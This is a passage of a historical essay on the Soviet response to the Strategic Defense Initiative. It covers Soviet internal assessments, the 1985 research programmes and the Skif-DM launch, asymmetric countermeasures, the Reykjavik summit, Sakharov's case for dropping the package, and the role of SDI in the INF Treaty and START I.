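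The rule on radars worked in that the United States noticed the violation long before it could have led to a nationwide defence, and the Soviet Union eventually backed down. But that took years, and a radar that was probably meant only to warn of an attack held up talks on reducing offensive weapons. The Soviet Union could have closed the same gap legally with radars on its remote north-eastern coast, though this would have cost more.

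## How did the Soviet Union react to the Strategic Defense Initiative?

Soon after Ronald Reagan proposed SDI in March 1983, a Soviet commission concluded that prototypes of the beam weapons SDI would need were unlikely to exist before about 2000. The Soviet government still approved a large research programme of its own in 1985 and launched a test craft for a laser weapon in 1987. It then turned to simpler ways of defeating an American defence. Much of this work had begun before SDI, and Soviet weapons designers wanted it for their own reasons.

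### What Reagan announced

Reagan made the proposal at the end of a televised speech on 23 March 1983, most of which defended his military budget. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) accepted that the threat of retaliation had helped to prevent nuclear war for more than three decades, but he wanted to replace it with weapons that could destroy missiles in flight. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* quotes his appeal to scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

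At first there was no programme behind these words. Reagan established SDI by a directive of 6 January 1984, and an office to run it followed in March. According to Day and Kennedy's *Barbarian in space*, funding for missile defence had reached nearly $3 billion a year by 1986. The money paid for research into lasers, particle beams and other weapons, none of which came close to deployment. The beam weapons were still far too weak, and by 1986 SDI's managers were turning to small interceptors that would ram missiles.

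Soviet leaders objected before any of the defences existed. Four days after the speech, *Pravda* published an interview with Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. He said the United States wanted to make the Soviet Union unable to retaliate, and called the plan "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union". *Soviet Views on SDI* (FitzGerald, 1987) found that Soviet politicians, officers and academics repeated this charge for the next four years.

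Soviet analysts could argue, without believing in a perfect shield, that missile defence would help the United States strike first and then stop a weakened, or "ragged", retaliation. Alexei Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on nuclear strategy, made this argument in 1984, writing that a defence in space would cope best with a "scattered" attack. American intelligence reasoned in the same way about Soviet defences, judging in an estimate from the period that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in them against a full American attack but would value them against a weakened one.

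FitzGerald took the Soviet statements seriously because they appeared in publications meant for Soviet readers, including military officers. She argued that the Soviet government was unlikely to mislead its own officers to deceive foreigners. But she acknowledged that Soviet writers had made many of the same charges against earlier American weapons, so the charges alone do not show how much the Strategic Defense Initiative worried them.

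### What Soviet experts told their leaders

Internal papers are a better guide to the Soviet response. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, by the arms control analyst Pavel Podvig, reconstructs that response mainly from the files of Vitaly Katayev, the official who privately conceded that the Krasnoyarsk radar contradicted the ABM Treaty. From 1974 to 1990 Katayev was a senior adviser to the Communist Party secretary responsible for the defence industry. His files contain official documents and notes, which are better evidence of what the government approved than of how frightened its leaders were.

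The files show little urgency in 1983. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw the weapons industry, held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of that year, but Podvig could link none of them to Reagan's proposal. Soviet leaders were accusing the United States of preparing to disarm them, but their officials had not yet grasped the scale of the programme. This is less surprising given that the United States did not formally set up SDI until January 1984.

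The commission asked for a secret technical assessment soon after the speech. Evgeny Velikhov, a prominent physicist, led a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives, which concluded that prototypes of directed-energy weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Velikhov and his colleagues also organised a public study, working closely with American scientists. Podvig thinks the two reports almost certainly reached very similar conclusions.

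Soviet experts could draw on their own failures in missile defence when assessing SDI. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran Terra-3, a large laser programme for missile defence, but ended it in 1978 because the lasers could not perform well enough to intercept warheads. Day and Kennedy cite the space historian Bart Hendrickx, who found that Soviet designers had also considered putting interceptors in orbit. The designers seem to have decided well before SDI that such a system was unrealistic and unaffordable.

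Soviet experts had ruled out a leakproof defence, but *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (Bateman, 2023) describes two worries that remained. Some analysts thought that even a partial defence could weaken the Soviet deterrent. Others feared that better sensors and software would widen the American lead in information technology, whether or not the shield worked. Both worries were harder to dismiss because nobody could be sure where the research would lead.

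The political and military leaders were more concerned about stability than the defence industry was. The industry's managers were enthusiastic about SDI because it helped them argue for their own projects. The technical reports may also have helped, since they recommended more research into directed energy despite expressing doubt that it would soon produce weapons. According to Podvig, warnings that new defences might be destabilising had almost no influence on the industry's plans, because the industry did not normally consider such questions when making decisions.

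### The Soviet counterpart to SDI

On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes, run by different ministries. D-20 covered ground-based missile defences, while SK-1000 covered space-based missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. Both were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a multilayered defence. The decision did not commit the government to deploying anything.

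The Soviet Union was therefore hedging, but remarkably early, with a target date about five years before the Velikhov commission expected even prototypes of directed-energy weapons. Technical forecasts are often wrong, so some margin made sense. American politics also contributed, because Washington was openly debating whether to abandon the limits in SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. To Soviet officials, the whole system of arms control seemed to be collapsing.

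Much of the programme was also older than SDI. The core of D-20 was A-135, a new version of the Moscow missile defence. The government had first approved A-135 in 1978. S-550, a mobile defence, continued work begun in the early 1960s. D-20 also included Sambo, which would fire metal rods at warheads just above a missile silo. Sambo was meant to protect the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate and had little in common with Reagan's vision of a shield for the whole country.

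SK-1000 looked more like SDI, but its contents were just as mixed. It covered research on using beam weapons against missiles and virtually every Soviet rocket and satellite programme then under way, including the Mir space station, the Energia heavy rocket, the Buran space shuttle and ordinary navigation satellites. Podvig suspects that the industry grouped them together to secure money more easily. The total size of SK-1000 is therefore a poor measure of how much the Soviet Union spent because of SDI.

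Soviet publications contained little sign of this programme. FitzGerald found few references to a matching system, and Soviet writers denied that their country was developing offensive weapons for space. She expected Moscow to prioritise better missiles and other countermeasures. This was becoming true by the time her study appeared in May 1987, but it does not describe the decisions of July 1985 well.

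The Soviet counterpart soon lost momentum. By 1987 new estimates suggested that A-135 and its successors could do much less than officials had hoped in 1985. The military had also set requirements for future defences that engineers could not meet. A-135 had been expected to stop up to 35 American Pershing II missiles based in Europe, but a treaty was about to remove those missiles. Podvig found no evidence that the directed-energy research in SK-1000 continued after 1987. A-135 entered experimental service in December 1989, and its interceptors were not all in place until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

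### Weapons against satellites

A space-based defence depends on satellites that an enemy can attack. The Soviet Union had deployed an anti-satellite weapon in the early 1970s and had several others in development. The table, based on Podvig's account, separates projects already under way when Reagan spoke from those that began later.

| Project | Purpose | Origin | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skif | Laser in orbit to attack satellites | 1976 | Test craft lost in May 1987; work stopped by September |
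| Kaskad | Interceptors in orbit to attack satellites | 1976 | Still active in 1990; probably ended soon after |
| IS-MU | Upgrade of the existing ground-launched weapon | By 1984 | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
| Kontakt | Anti-satellite rocket carried by a fighter aircraft | November 1984 | Never reached flight tests |
| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite interceptors launched on ICBMs | 1985 | One test flight as a weapon, in November 1990 |
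| Kamin | Mines in space | 1985 | Still active in 1990; probably ended soon after |

Kontakt began after Reagan's speech, but it was a response to a different American programme, a rocket that an F-15 fighter could fire at satellites. The Soviet government approved Kontakt two weeks after the rocket's second test. In an earlier version of his study, Podvig (2013) writes that the project continued even after Congress halted tests of the American weapon in 1985. Naryad-V and Kamin are more likely to have been responses to SDI, because they were new projects in the 1985 programme and one of their purposes was to attack the satellites of an American missile defence.

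SDI's effect on Skif is the hardest to judge. Day and Kennedy think Reagan's speech gave Skif's supporters the argument they needed to get it funded. Podvig found no document linking SDI to the 1984 decision to speed the project up. He thinks the more likely reason was that Energia, a rocket powerful enough to launch Skif, was nearly ready, though SDI probably made lobbying easier. The two accounts are compatible. Skif predated SDI, but SDI may have helped a project that had yet to produce any hardware after eight years.

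The designers planned to start with a demonstration craft, Skif-D. When the Buran shuttle fell behind schedule, the Energia rocket needed another payload for its first flight, so officials ordered a simpler version called Skif-DM. It was little more than a dummy at first, but the minister in charge then insisted that it do something useful in orbit, first for a week and later for a month. At one point, more than 70 companies were working on Skif, under deadlines that many of the engineers thought impossible.

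The finished craft weighed about 80 tonnes and was roughly 40 metres long. It carried a radar and a low-power laser for aiming, and balloons to release as practice targets, but not the main laser. It would also test a way of venting the gas from a future laser without pushing the craft off course. That laser would have released carbon dioxide, which American analysts might have recognised, so the engineers used xenon and krypton instead to make the test look like a scientific experiment.

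By the time the spacecraft was ready, Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, was trying to persuade the United States not to test weapons in space. A Soviet laser experiment would have embarrassed him. In early 1987 the authorities cancelled the target and gas experiments, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved the launch only at the last moment.

Energia took off on 15 May 1987 and worked well. After separating from the rocket, Skif-DM was supposed to turn halfway round and fire its engines to reach orbit. A software error made it keep turning, so it was pointing the wrong way when the engines fired. The craft fell back into the atmosphere and broke up over the Pacific. All work on its successor had stopped by September, though Podvig found no formal order ending the project.

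Later writers have sometimes made Skif-DM sound more dangerous than it was. Arms Control Wonk's *Polyus Skif* casts doubt on the space writer James Oberg's claim that the craft is believed to have carried a working particle beam. Smithsonian Magazine says that in October 1986 the Soviet Union was closer than the United States to fielding a weapon in space. That may be true, since the Soviet Union had built a large test craft, but it lacked its main laser and was still a long way from being a weapon. American officials worried by Soviet laser research would have faced much the same uncertainty that SDI created in Moscow.

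### The fear of "space-strike weapons"

Soviet officials often avoided the name SDI and spoke of "space-strike weapons". The term covered devices that could attack targets on the ground as well as missiles in flight. Peter Westwick, a historian of Cold War science, argues that the term was more than propaganda. Some Soviet scientists persuaded political and military leaders that SDI could be used for attack even if it never worked as a shield.

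Westwick told Day and Kennedy that one theory in the Kremlin was that a laser in orbit might kill the entire Politburo while its members stood outside at the May Day parade. Arbatov wrote in 1984 that combat stations in orbit could strike political and military leaders, armed forces and industry. In a June 1985 letter to Reagan, Gorbachev complained that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon, and said that neither country could rely on the other's assurances about its intentions.

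Westwick's argument helps explain why Soviet leaders worried about a shield that their own experts expected to fail. The Soviet Union might defeat a laser defence by launching too many missiles at once or protecting them from the beam, but neither step would help an aircraft on a runway or a leader on a parade stand. However, a laser too weak to damage a missile would probably also be a poor weapon against targets on the ground. Lack of power was one of the main problems in the 1980s, so this fear was mostly about lasers that might exist later.

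American experts disagreed about how dangerous missile-defence lasers would be if used to attack. In 1985 the analysts Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set cities on fire within minutes. The following year physicists from the National Academy of Sciences told the State Department that lasers would start fires inefficiently and do little against missile silos. The physicists said lasers might threaten aircraft, submarines in port or people's eyesight, but nuclear missiles would be much more effective.

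Soviet leaders were still suspicious of American motives, because they had to explain why a technically advanced country would spend billions on a shield that Soviet scientists thought impossible. They had recently faced a similar puzzle over the American space shuttle. The historian Asif Siddiqi says Soviet officials could not see how the shuttle made economic sense, so they assumed it had a hidden military purpose, such as carrying weapons or bombing Moscow. They built their own shuttle, Buran, partly in response. If a programme seems unworkable, a rival may therefore conclude that its stated purpose cannot be the real one, and be alarmed for that reason.

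There is some evidence that Soviet officials took the idea of attack from space seriously. SK-1000 included research into Soviet weapons for striking the ground from orbit, though this could also have reflected the ambitions of the designers. Podvig's account puts much more weight on the threat to the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. The anti-satellite programmes are consistent with either fear, because destroying an American laser in orbit would have dealt with both. The changes that designers proposed to Soviet missiles are better evidence of concern about retaliation, since they would have been useful only against missile defences.

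### The "asymmetric response"

By 1986, according to Westwick, Gorbachev was asking his advisers whether they should be so afraid of SDI, though he still called it dangerous. On 14 October 1986, two days after a summit with Reagan ended without agreement on SDI, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures. Gorbachev publicly promised an "asymmetrical" response, one that would defeat an American defence without copying it.

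The resulting proposals reached the Soviet Defence Council in July 1987 and were approved soon afterwards. One programme, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), would help Soviet missiles survive an attack and get past a defence. The other, Kontseptsiya-R, brought together several of the weapons that could attack American satellites. Like the earlier programmes, these included existing work. Some of the main projects had begun in 1984 or earlier, and the Soviet Union had started a new cycle of missile modernisation around 1983.

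Several of the missile projects aimed to defeat a defence that would attack missiles during the boost phase. New engines would shorten that phase, heat-absorbing coatings would protect missiles from lasers, and rotating a missile would stop a beam from heating one spot for long. Designers also studied better decoys, manoeuvrable warheads, and ways of blinding the defence's sensors.

The most ambitious idea was the "modular missile". The R-36M2, a heavy Soviet ICBM, would carry eight second stages instead of one. Soon after launch, the defence would have to find and hit eight rockets rather than a single missile carrying all the warheads. A smaller ICBM would carry between five and ten second stages. The project's own estimates suggested the design would not greatly reduce the weight each missile could deliver.

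Such estimates call for some caution, because the people making them wanted the project to go ahead. Podvig accepts that the countermeasures in general would have reduced the missiles' performance very little, but American physicists, including those who doubted SDI, expected heat shielding alone to take up much more of a missile's capacity. But the Soviet missile programme relied on several measures and did not need every one to work well.

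In one comparison in the Soviet documents, officials estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. This supports the view that attacking a defence in space was much cheaper than building one, but it exaggerates the difference because SK-1000 included a space shuttle, a space station and other projects that had little to do with missile defence. The figures also leave out Protivodeystviye, so they do not give the full cost of the asymmetric response.

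The Soviet Union never deployed the Protivodeystviye measures, which were contingency plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. A planning memo from January 1987 covered four cases, including one in which the United States waited until both countries had halved their nuclear forces and then left all the treaties. In any case, the changes would have had to wait for the next generation of missiles, which the military did not expect to deploy until the mid-1990s.

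This timetable was reassuring for a country facing a defence that might appear around 2000. The Soviet Union could design countermeasures straight away and build them as it routinely replaced old missiles, so it did not need a crash programme in case SDI succeeded. Bateman reports that Gorbachev's advisers had persuaded him by February 1987 that such countermeasures would be effective and affordable, although some senior officials continued to worry about SDI after that.

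One of the new projects, Albatros, was approved in February 1987. It was to be an ICBM with a warhead that glided through the atmosphere to avoid space-based defences. The government cancelled the missile in 1989, but engineers tested the gliding vehicle twice in 1990 and Russia tested it again in 2004. Soviet designers were looking for ways to keep large ballistic missiles useful, whereas American supporters of SDI had hoped the programme would make the Soviet Union lose interest in them.

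### Fear and contracts

Albatros also shows how hard it is to separate military need from a designer's ambitions. NPO Mashinostroyeniya, which proposed it, was the only Soviet missile design bureau without a new ICBM in development, and Podvig describes the project as a way for the bureau to get one. The gliding warhead was a sensible response to a space-based defence, but the bureau would have needed a new missile project even without Reagan's speech.

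The dispute over the anti-satellite weapon IS-MU is clearer evidence of industry pressure. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to end the project, in order to strengthen the Soviet position in arms talks. The industry replied that the country would need the weapon to destroy SDI's satellites or as a bargaining chip. By then the United States had moved away from the lasers that first made SDI famous, and Soviet leaders had mostly stopped treating SDI as urgent. IS-MU entered service in 1991 and left service two years later.

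Podvig found no evidence that the Soviet response to SDI added noticeably to the military burden on the economy. The most expensive projects predated SDI, and most of the others never got beyond research on paper. He warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he relies mainly on what the industry built and tested. This evidence casts doubt on the popular account that SDI forced the Soviet Union into a new arms race it could not afford, but it is too weak to estimate what SDI cost the Soviet Union.

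The leaders' concern appears to have been real, despite the pressure from industry. They refused for years to cut offensive weapons without limits on missile defence, even though they badly wanted to reduce the nuclear danger and military spending. But the documents are more consistent with limited fear than with panic. None of the early missile projects was a crash programme, and the leaders lost interest in the Soviet counterpart to SDI within about two years of approving it.

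SDI's most important effect may have been to change who won arguments inside the Soviet government. Podvig thinks it strengthened officials who saw security as a contest and benefited from the arms race. In 1985 political leaders had no convincing alternative to the defence industry's plan, and they were not confident they could control what the industry would build next. This gave them another reason to seek limits on SDI, since an unrestricted American programme made it harder to refuse their own weapons designers.

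## Did the Strategic Defense Initiative obstruct arms control or help it?

SDI was the main reason Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev left Reykjavik in October 1986 without a deal to get rid of their nuclear weapons. Yet SDI was still running in December 1987, when they signed a treaty to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and in July 1991, when the two countries signed START I, which cut their long-range weapons. After Reykjavik, Gorbachev had stopped insisting that the United States limit SDI first.

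### From Geneva to Reykjavik

The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in November 1983, when the United States began to deploy intermediate-range missiles in Europe. These missiles could not cross an ocean, but they could reach Soviet territory within minutes. New talks opened in Geneva in 1985 and covered space weapons, long-range weapons and intermediate-range missiles in parallel.

Podvig thinks SDI probably made it harder for Soviet negotiators to return to arms talks, though some people credit it with bringing them back. Soviet officials believed that cuts in offensive weapons were impossible without limits on defences, and the talks could start only after Washington agreed to discuss space weapons. The Soviet Union also returned with much the same positions on offensive weapons as in 1983. If its main aim had been to stop SDI, it would have had good reason to offer more.

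In January 1986, two months after first meeting Reagan in Geneva, Gorbachev proposed that all nuclear powers give up their nuclear weapons by 2000 and ban weapons in space. According to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, the Soviet General Staff had drafted the plan, partly because the Soviet Union would have kept its advantage in conventional forces. Reagan took the proposal seriously, but most of his allies and much of his own government opposed it, and his reply dealt only with intermediate-range missiles.

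### What each side offered at Reykjavik

American officials did not expect Gorbachev to bring much to Reykjavik. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, saw SDI as a bargaining chip. According to *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, by SDI's first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, Shultz advised Reagan to give the Soviet side "the sleeves from our vest" and let them think they had got the overcoat.

Gorbachev arrived with large concessions, offering to halve long-range weapons and to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe without counting British and French ones. The second offer was in effect the "zero option" that Reagan had proposed in 1981. But he offered everything as a package, so the United States could have none of it without accepting limits on SDI.

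By the last session, on 12 October, the two sides were close to agreement. The table is based on the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*.

| Issue | American offer | Soviet terms |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the ABM Treaty | Neither side may leave for ten years | The same |
| By the end of 1991 | Halve long-range nuclear weapons | The same |
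| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles | Eliminate all long-range nuclear weapons, including bombers |
| Testing for SDI | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits | Only in the laboratory |

The American offer would also have let either side deploy a defence after ten years, unless they agreed otherwise.

The dispute over bombers did not last. When Gorbachev objected to the American wording, Reagan asked whether they might eliminate every nuclear weapon, including bombs and battlefield systems. Gorbachev said they could, and Shultz replied, "Then let's do it." But the talks broke down over where the United States could test SDI.

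Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, found no direct contradictions between the American and Soviet transcripts, although they end differently. In the Soviet transcript, Reagan tells Gorbachev, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway." The American transcript omits this and ends with a polite exchange about Nancy Reagan. In the writer Christopher Klein's account, Gorbachev instead accuses Reagan of not wanting a deal, and Reagan answers, "You could have said 'yes.'" The two men may have said this on their way out, but it is not in the Soviet transcript.

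### Why the laboratory mattered

The ABM Treaty banned the testing of defences based in space, but the Reagan administration had adopted a "broad interpretation" under which the ban covered only the kinds of technology that existed in 1972, such as interceptor missiles. This interpretation allowed the United States to test lasers and other new devices in space, though not to deploy them. A promise to obey the treaty therefore did not satisfy Gorbachev, who wanted the agreement to mention the laboratory. Otherwise, he said, one side could "conduct such work where it pleases" and still claim to be obeying the treaty.

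Gorbachev was mainly concerned about lead time. Under the American plan, both countries would have eliminated their ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, and either could then deploy a defence. If the United States had spent the ten years before that testing in space, it might have had one ready. If it had kept its work in the laboratory, it would still have needed years of tests, giving the Soviet Union time to respond. Gorbachev told Reagan that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he accepted the American terms.

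The Soviet Union had reason to fear a missile shield even if both sides gave up their missiles, although the United States would then have had none left for a first strike. Soviet forces would have been vulnerable while they were shrinking, and a country with a defence would have had a large advantage if either side later rebuilt its missiles in secret. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media notes that Soviet officials also worried that tests in space could lead to offensive weapons.

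Reagan compared SDI to a gas mask, which people might sensibly keep after a ban on chemical weapons in case a madman broke the ban. Gorbachev replied that he had heard about gas masks and maniacs "probably ten times already". Reagan also said that some experiments could not be done indoors, and that if he accepted the word "laboratory", his critics at home would accuse him of breaking his promise to the American people.

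Reagan and Gorbachev may both have exaggerated what was at stake in the proposal to confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. The Soviet commission on beam weapons had not expected even prototypes until several years after the limits would have ended. Yonas recalls that SDI had few if any technical accomplishments in 1986. The limits would have delayed some work, especially on small interceptors, but most of the beam weapons were far from ready for space.

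Even without the dispute over SDI, the two countries might not have given up their nuclear weapons. After the summit, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that eliminating ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. Reagan's instructions for the follow-up left out what he had said about abolishing all nuclear weapons.

On 30 October the Politburo discussed softening its position on SDI to allow tests in the air and at ground sites, but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton say Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. This seems too strong, because the new position still banned the tests in space that Gorbachev had most wanted to prevent. When the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, raised the subject in November, Shultz refused to discuss what the treaty allowed.

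The broad interpretation also met resistance in the US Congress, where Democrats controlled both houses from January 1987. Sam Nunn, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, told Reagan that Congress would cut SDI's funding deeply if the administration used this interpretation to test a defence in space. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist who advised on arms control at the time, recounts this in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (2017). Nunn's threat gave the Soviet Union some of the protection that Gorbachev had failed to get at Reykjavik.

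### Reagan's offer to share the technology

Reagan answered the charge that SDI would give the United States an advantage by offering to share the system. In a November 1985 interview quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *SDI RIP* (2013), he told Soviet journalists that the United States would not deploy it until it had done away with its nuclear missiles, and would then make the system available to other countries, including the Soviet Union.

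Gorbachev thought Reagan's promise to share the defence was ridiculous, and said that the United States would not even share its milking machines. His scepticism was reasonable. The American government was trying to keep modern technology out of Soviet hands, and SDI would have used some of the most advanced technology it had. Reagan would also leave office in January 1989, long before there was a working defence to share, and his successors might not keep his promise. By the time Gorbachev found out whether they would, the Soviet Union might have given up most of its missiles.

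Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser at Reykjavik, gave a similar reason for rejecting the American plan as a whole. He told the US negotiator Paul Nitze that it required "an exceptional level of trust".

Savranskaya and Blanton suggest that Gorbachev could have accepted Reagan's offer and left him to deliver it. The American military would probably have objected strongly, but the public in both countries and in Europe would have wanted the deal to succeed. This might have worked if the Soviet Union could have delayed its cuts until it saw the technology. Without that condition, Gorbachev would have been relying on the trust that Arbatov said was missing.

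### Sakharov's case for ignoring SDI

Andrei Sakharov was a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. Gorbachev released him from internal exile in December 1986. Two months later, at a forum of scientists in Moscow, Sakharov argued that the Soviet Union should negotiate cuts in nuclear weapons without waiting for an agreement on SDI.

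Sakharov expected SDI to be a "Maginot line in space", as costly and useless as the French forts that German armies went around in 1940. The Soviet Union could attack SDI's satellites, confuse the defence with decoys or overwhelm it with warheads. He also rejected the common fear that a poor defence could still stop a weakened Soviet retaliation. He said the retaliation might not be very weak, and that most methods of defeating the defence in a full attack would also work in a retaliation.

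He then took up what he thought was the best argument for the package. A defence that could not stop the existing Soviet force might stop a much smaller one, so if the Soviet Union cut its missiles first and the United States then deployed SDI, the Soviet Union might be practically disarmed. This was a serious worry in early 1987, because Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, had just called for early deployment, including interceptors in space.

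Sakharov answered by comparing the outcomes of the two policies. If the Soviet Union kept the package, he expected the arms race to continue and the United States to deploy SDI anyway. If it dropped the package, cuts could begin, and SDI would probably lose support in America. At worst, the United States would deploy SDI during the cuts. The Soviet Union could then stop cutting, replace its vulnerable silo-based missiles with mobile ones, and develop weapons against American satellites. He thought this would cost about as much as keeping the package and continuing the arms race.

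On this reasoning, the Soviet Union had a good chance of doing better without the package and little risk of doing worse. The argument did not depend on SDI being certain to fail. Sakharov accepted that research might bring unexpected successes, and he did not expect either country to stop doing research.

Sakharov's argument required the Soviet Union to have enough time to respond. Weinberger's network would have taken several years to build, and the Soviet Union could have watched the launches. But Sakharov gave no figures for the cost of the response, and he may have underestimated how hard it would be to restart production after years of cuts. His case was strongest for the first round of cuts, which would still have left the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads.

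Two Soviet participants, including Evgeny Velikhov, who had led the official study of beam weapons, argued against some of Sakharov's ideas at the forum. *Pravda* reported Sakharov's criticism of SDI but not his criticism of the Soviet package.

### Gorbachev unties the package

Gorbachev did not appear to have changed his mind when the forum ended. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that in his closing speech on 16 February he accused Reagan of scorning a pledge to prevent an arms race in space. But on 26 February the Politburo agreed to separate intermediate-range missiles from the rest of the package, and Gorbachev announced the change two days later.

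In *Perestroika*, published that year, Gorbachev wrote that the discussions at the forum had made a great impression on him and that the decision followed when he reported them to the Politburo. Some historians give Sakharov much of the credit. Gorbachev may also have known Sakharov's views before the forum, because the KGB had secretly recorded Sakharov discussing arms control with von Hippel and another American and had sent Gorbachev a partial transcript.

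Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, has a larger role in the Soviet records. The National Security Archive (2019) describes his memorandum of 25 February as the most powerful argument for untying the package. Yakovlev reasoned mostly from American politics. Reagan had less than two years left in office, and the right wing of his party was strong. Yakovlev argued that if Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was president, he needed to sign one on intermediate-range missiles as soon as possible.

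Gorbachev had also become less afraid of SDI. He had told the Politburo to "stop being afraid" of it as early as March 1986, but he let it block an agreement seven months later. Savranskaya and Blanton think that by early 1987 Soviet scientists had helped reassure him, and the two summits had made the United States seem less threatening. He believed the Soviet Union could defeat SDI for a tenth of what the United States would spend on it.

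Podvig (2013) puts more weight on Soviet plans for such countermeasures. He says these plans gave the leadership the confidence to drop its opposition to SDI by the summer of 1987. They do not easily explain the February decision, because the military and the defence industry did not present the completed plans until July. But they may well have helped the government later accept cuts in long-range weapons.

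Gorbachev still cared about tests in space. According to notes published by the National Security Archive as *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, he told the Politburo on 26 February that he wanted to invite Shultz to Moscow, first of all to "cut off the broad interpretation of the ABM treaty". At the same meeting Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested taking the SS-20, the main Soviet intermediate-range missile, out of the package, which he called a step backwards.

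### The INF Treaty and START I

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December 1987. It eliminated about 2,700 missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. The Soviet Union accepted much larger cuts than the United States and got no limits on SDI in return.

The most controversial Soviet concession was giving up the Oka, a new missile tested only to a range of 400 kilometres. The treaty covered missiles with ranges of 500 kilometres or more, but Gorbachev agreed in April 1987 to include the Oka after Shultz told him that the United States would otherwise have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of them. It therefore made this concession in response to a threat to deploy missiles in Europe, not because of SDI.

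Shevardnadze later answered criticism of this concession by claiming in his memoirs that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had sat next to Gorbachev during the talks on this class of missile. Akhromeyev wrote in his own memoirs that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had deliberately kept him out. The transcripts support Akhromeyev, who arrived only after the discussion had moved on to long-range weapons.

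At the Washington summit the Soviet Union also effectively stopped treating SDI as an obstacle to cuts in long-range weapons, according to Podvig, although the two sides went on discussing it. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in principle to halve their long-range warheads, and their agreement became the basis for START I. When the two countries signed START I in 1991, the Soviet government declared that it might withdraw if the United States left or seriously violated the ABM Treaty. This was close to Sakharov's advice, under which the Soviet Union would make cuts first and could stop if the United States went ahead with a defence.

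American spending on missile defence continued at about $5 billion a year (in 2016 prices) under the next two presidents. Even so, von Hippel found that by 2017 the number of warheads on American and Russian long-range missiles had fallen to about a fifth of what it was when he spoke with Sakharov.

An ambitious defence programme therefore does not always prevent deep cuts, and the damage it does to arms control need not last. But conditions were unusually favourable. The ABM Treaty remained in force until 2002, Congress had resisted tests in space, and SDI had produced nothing that the United States could quickly deploy. The cuts might have stopped if any of these conditions had changed in the late 1980s.

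### Did SDI help to end the Cold War?

Some historians go further and argue that SDI forced the Soviet Union to make concessions and hastened its collapse. Yonas quotes John Lewis Gaddis, a leading Cold War historian, who thought SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge". Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, called SDI the greatest sting operation in history.

The best evidence for this view comes from Gorbachev. Before Reykjavik he warned that the Soviet Union would lose a new stage of the arms race because it was "already at the limit of our possibilities". His military advisers had told him that Soviet research on space-based defences was four or five years behind. In 2014 Shultz told Yonas that Gorbachev had been convinced the United States already had successful SDI technology.

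All this suggests that Gorbachev badly wanted to avoid an arms race in space, but not that SDI brought about the concessions in the treaties. At Reykjavik he offered cuts in exchange for limits on SDI, and he withdrew the offer when Reagan refused. He signed the INF Treaty only after he had stopped asking for those limits. James Schlesinger, a former US defense secretary, called SDI "the quintessential bargain chip", but Reagan never traded it for anything.

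There is even less evidence that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, given how little of the Soviet response was new. Yonas compares the idea to knocking over a sumo wrestler with a feather. Sakharov, who died in 1989, wrongly saw no chance of a Soviet collapse, but the collapse could have had many causes besides SDI.

Podvig argues that SDI delayed agreements that Gorbachev wanted for other reasons. Soviet leaders were ready to postpone cuts until the United States changed its position on missile defences. The Soviet defence industry also told Gorbachev that he could not accept any reductions while SDI continued.

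Reagan blamed the delay on the Soviet package, complaining in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian) that its focus was "killing the US Strategic Defense Initiative". He had a point, because the Soviet government chose to make the cuts conditional and dropped the condition four months after Reykjavik. The National Security Archive (2005) blames both Gorbachev's package and Reagan's commitment to SDI for the failure. SDI probably delayed the INF Treaty by about a year. Its effect on START I is harder to judge, because long-range weapons raised many other disputes.

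Michael Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk, gives SDI more credit. He thinks it helped to produce the treaties, but only after technical, political and financial limits had effectively grounded missile defence. Even on his account, SDI helped arms control most once it had become less threatening.

SDI clearly mattered in the negotiations, though several Soviet participants have said that it had little effect. Velikhov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet negotiators and military experts had expected American weapons in space by 1990. Vitaly Shlykov, a former military intelligence official, said that nobody had even considered a practical response to SDI, but the Soviet leadership approved both research programmes and countermeasures. Velikhov and the space scientist Roald Sagdeev may be right that SDI did not cause the Soviet collapse. In interviews in 1993, Velikhov called that idea "a kind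 of a historic injustice" and Sagdeev called it "nonsense".

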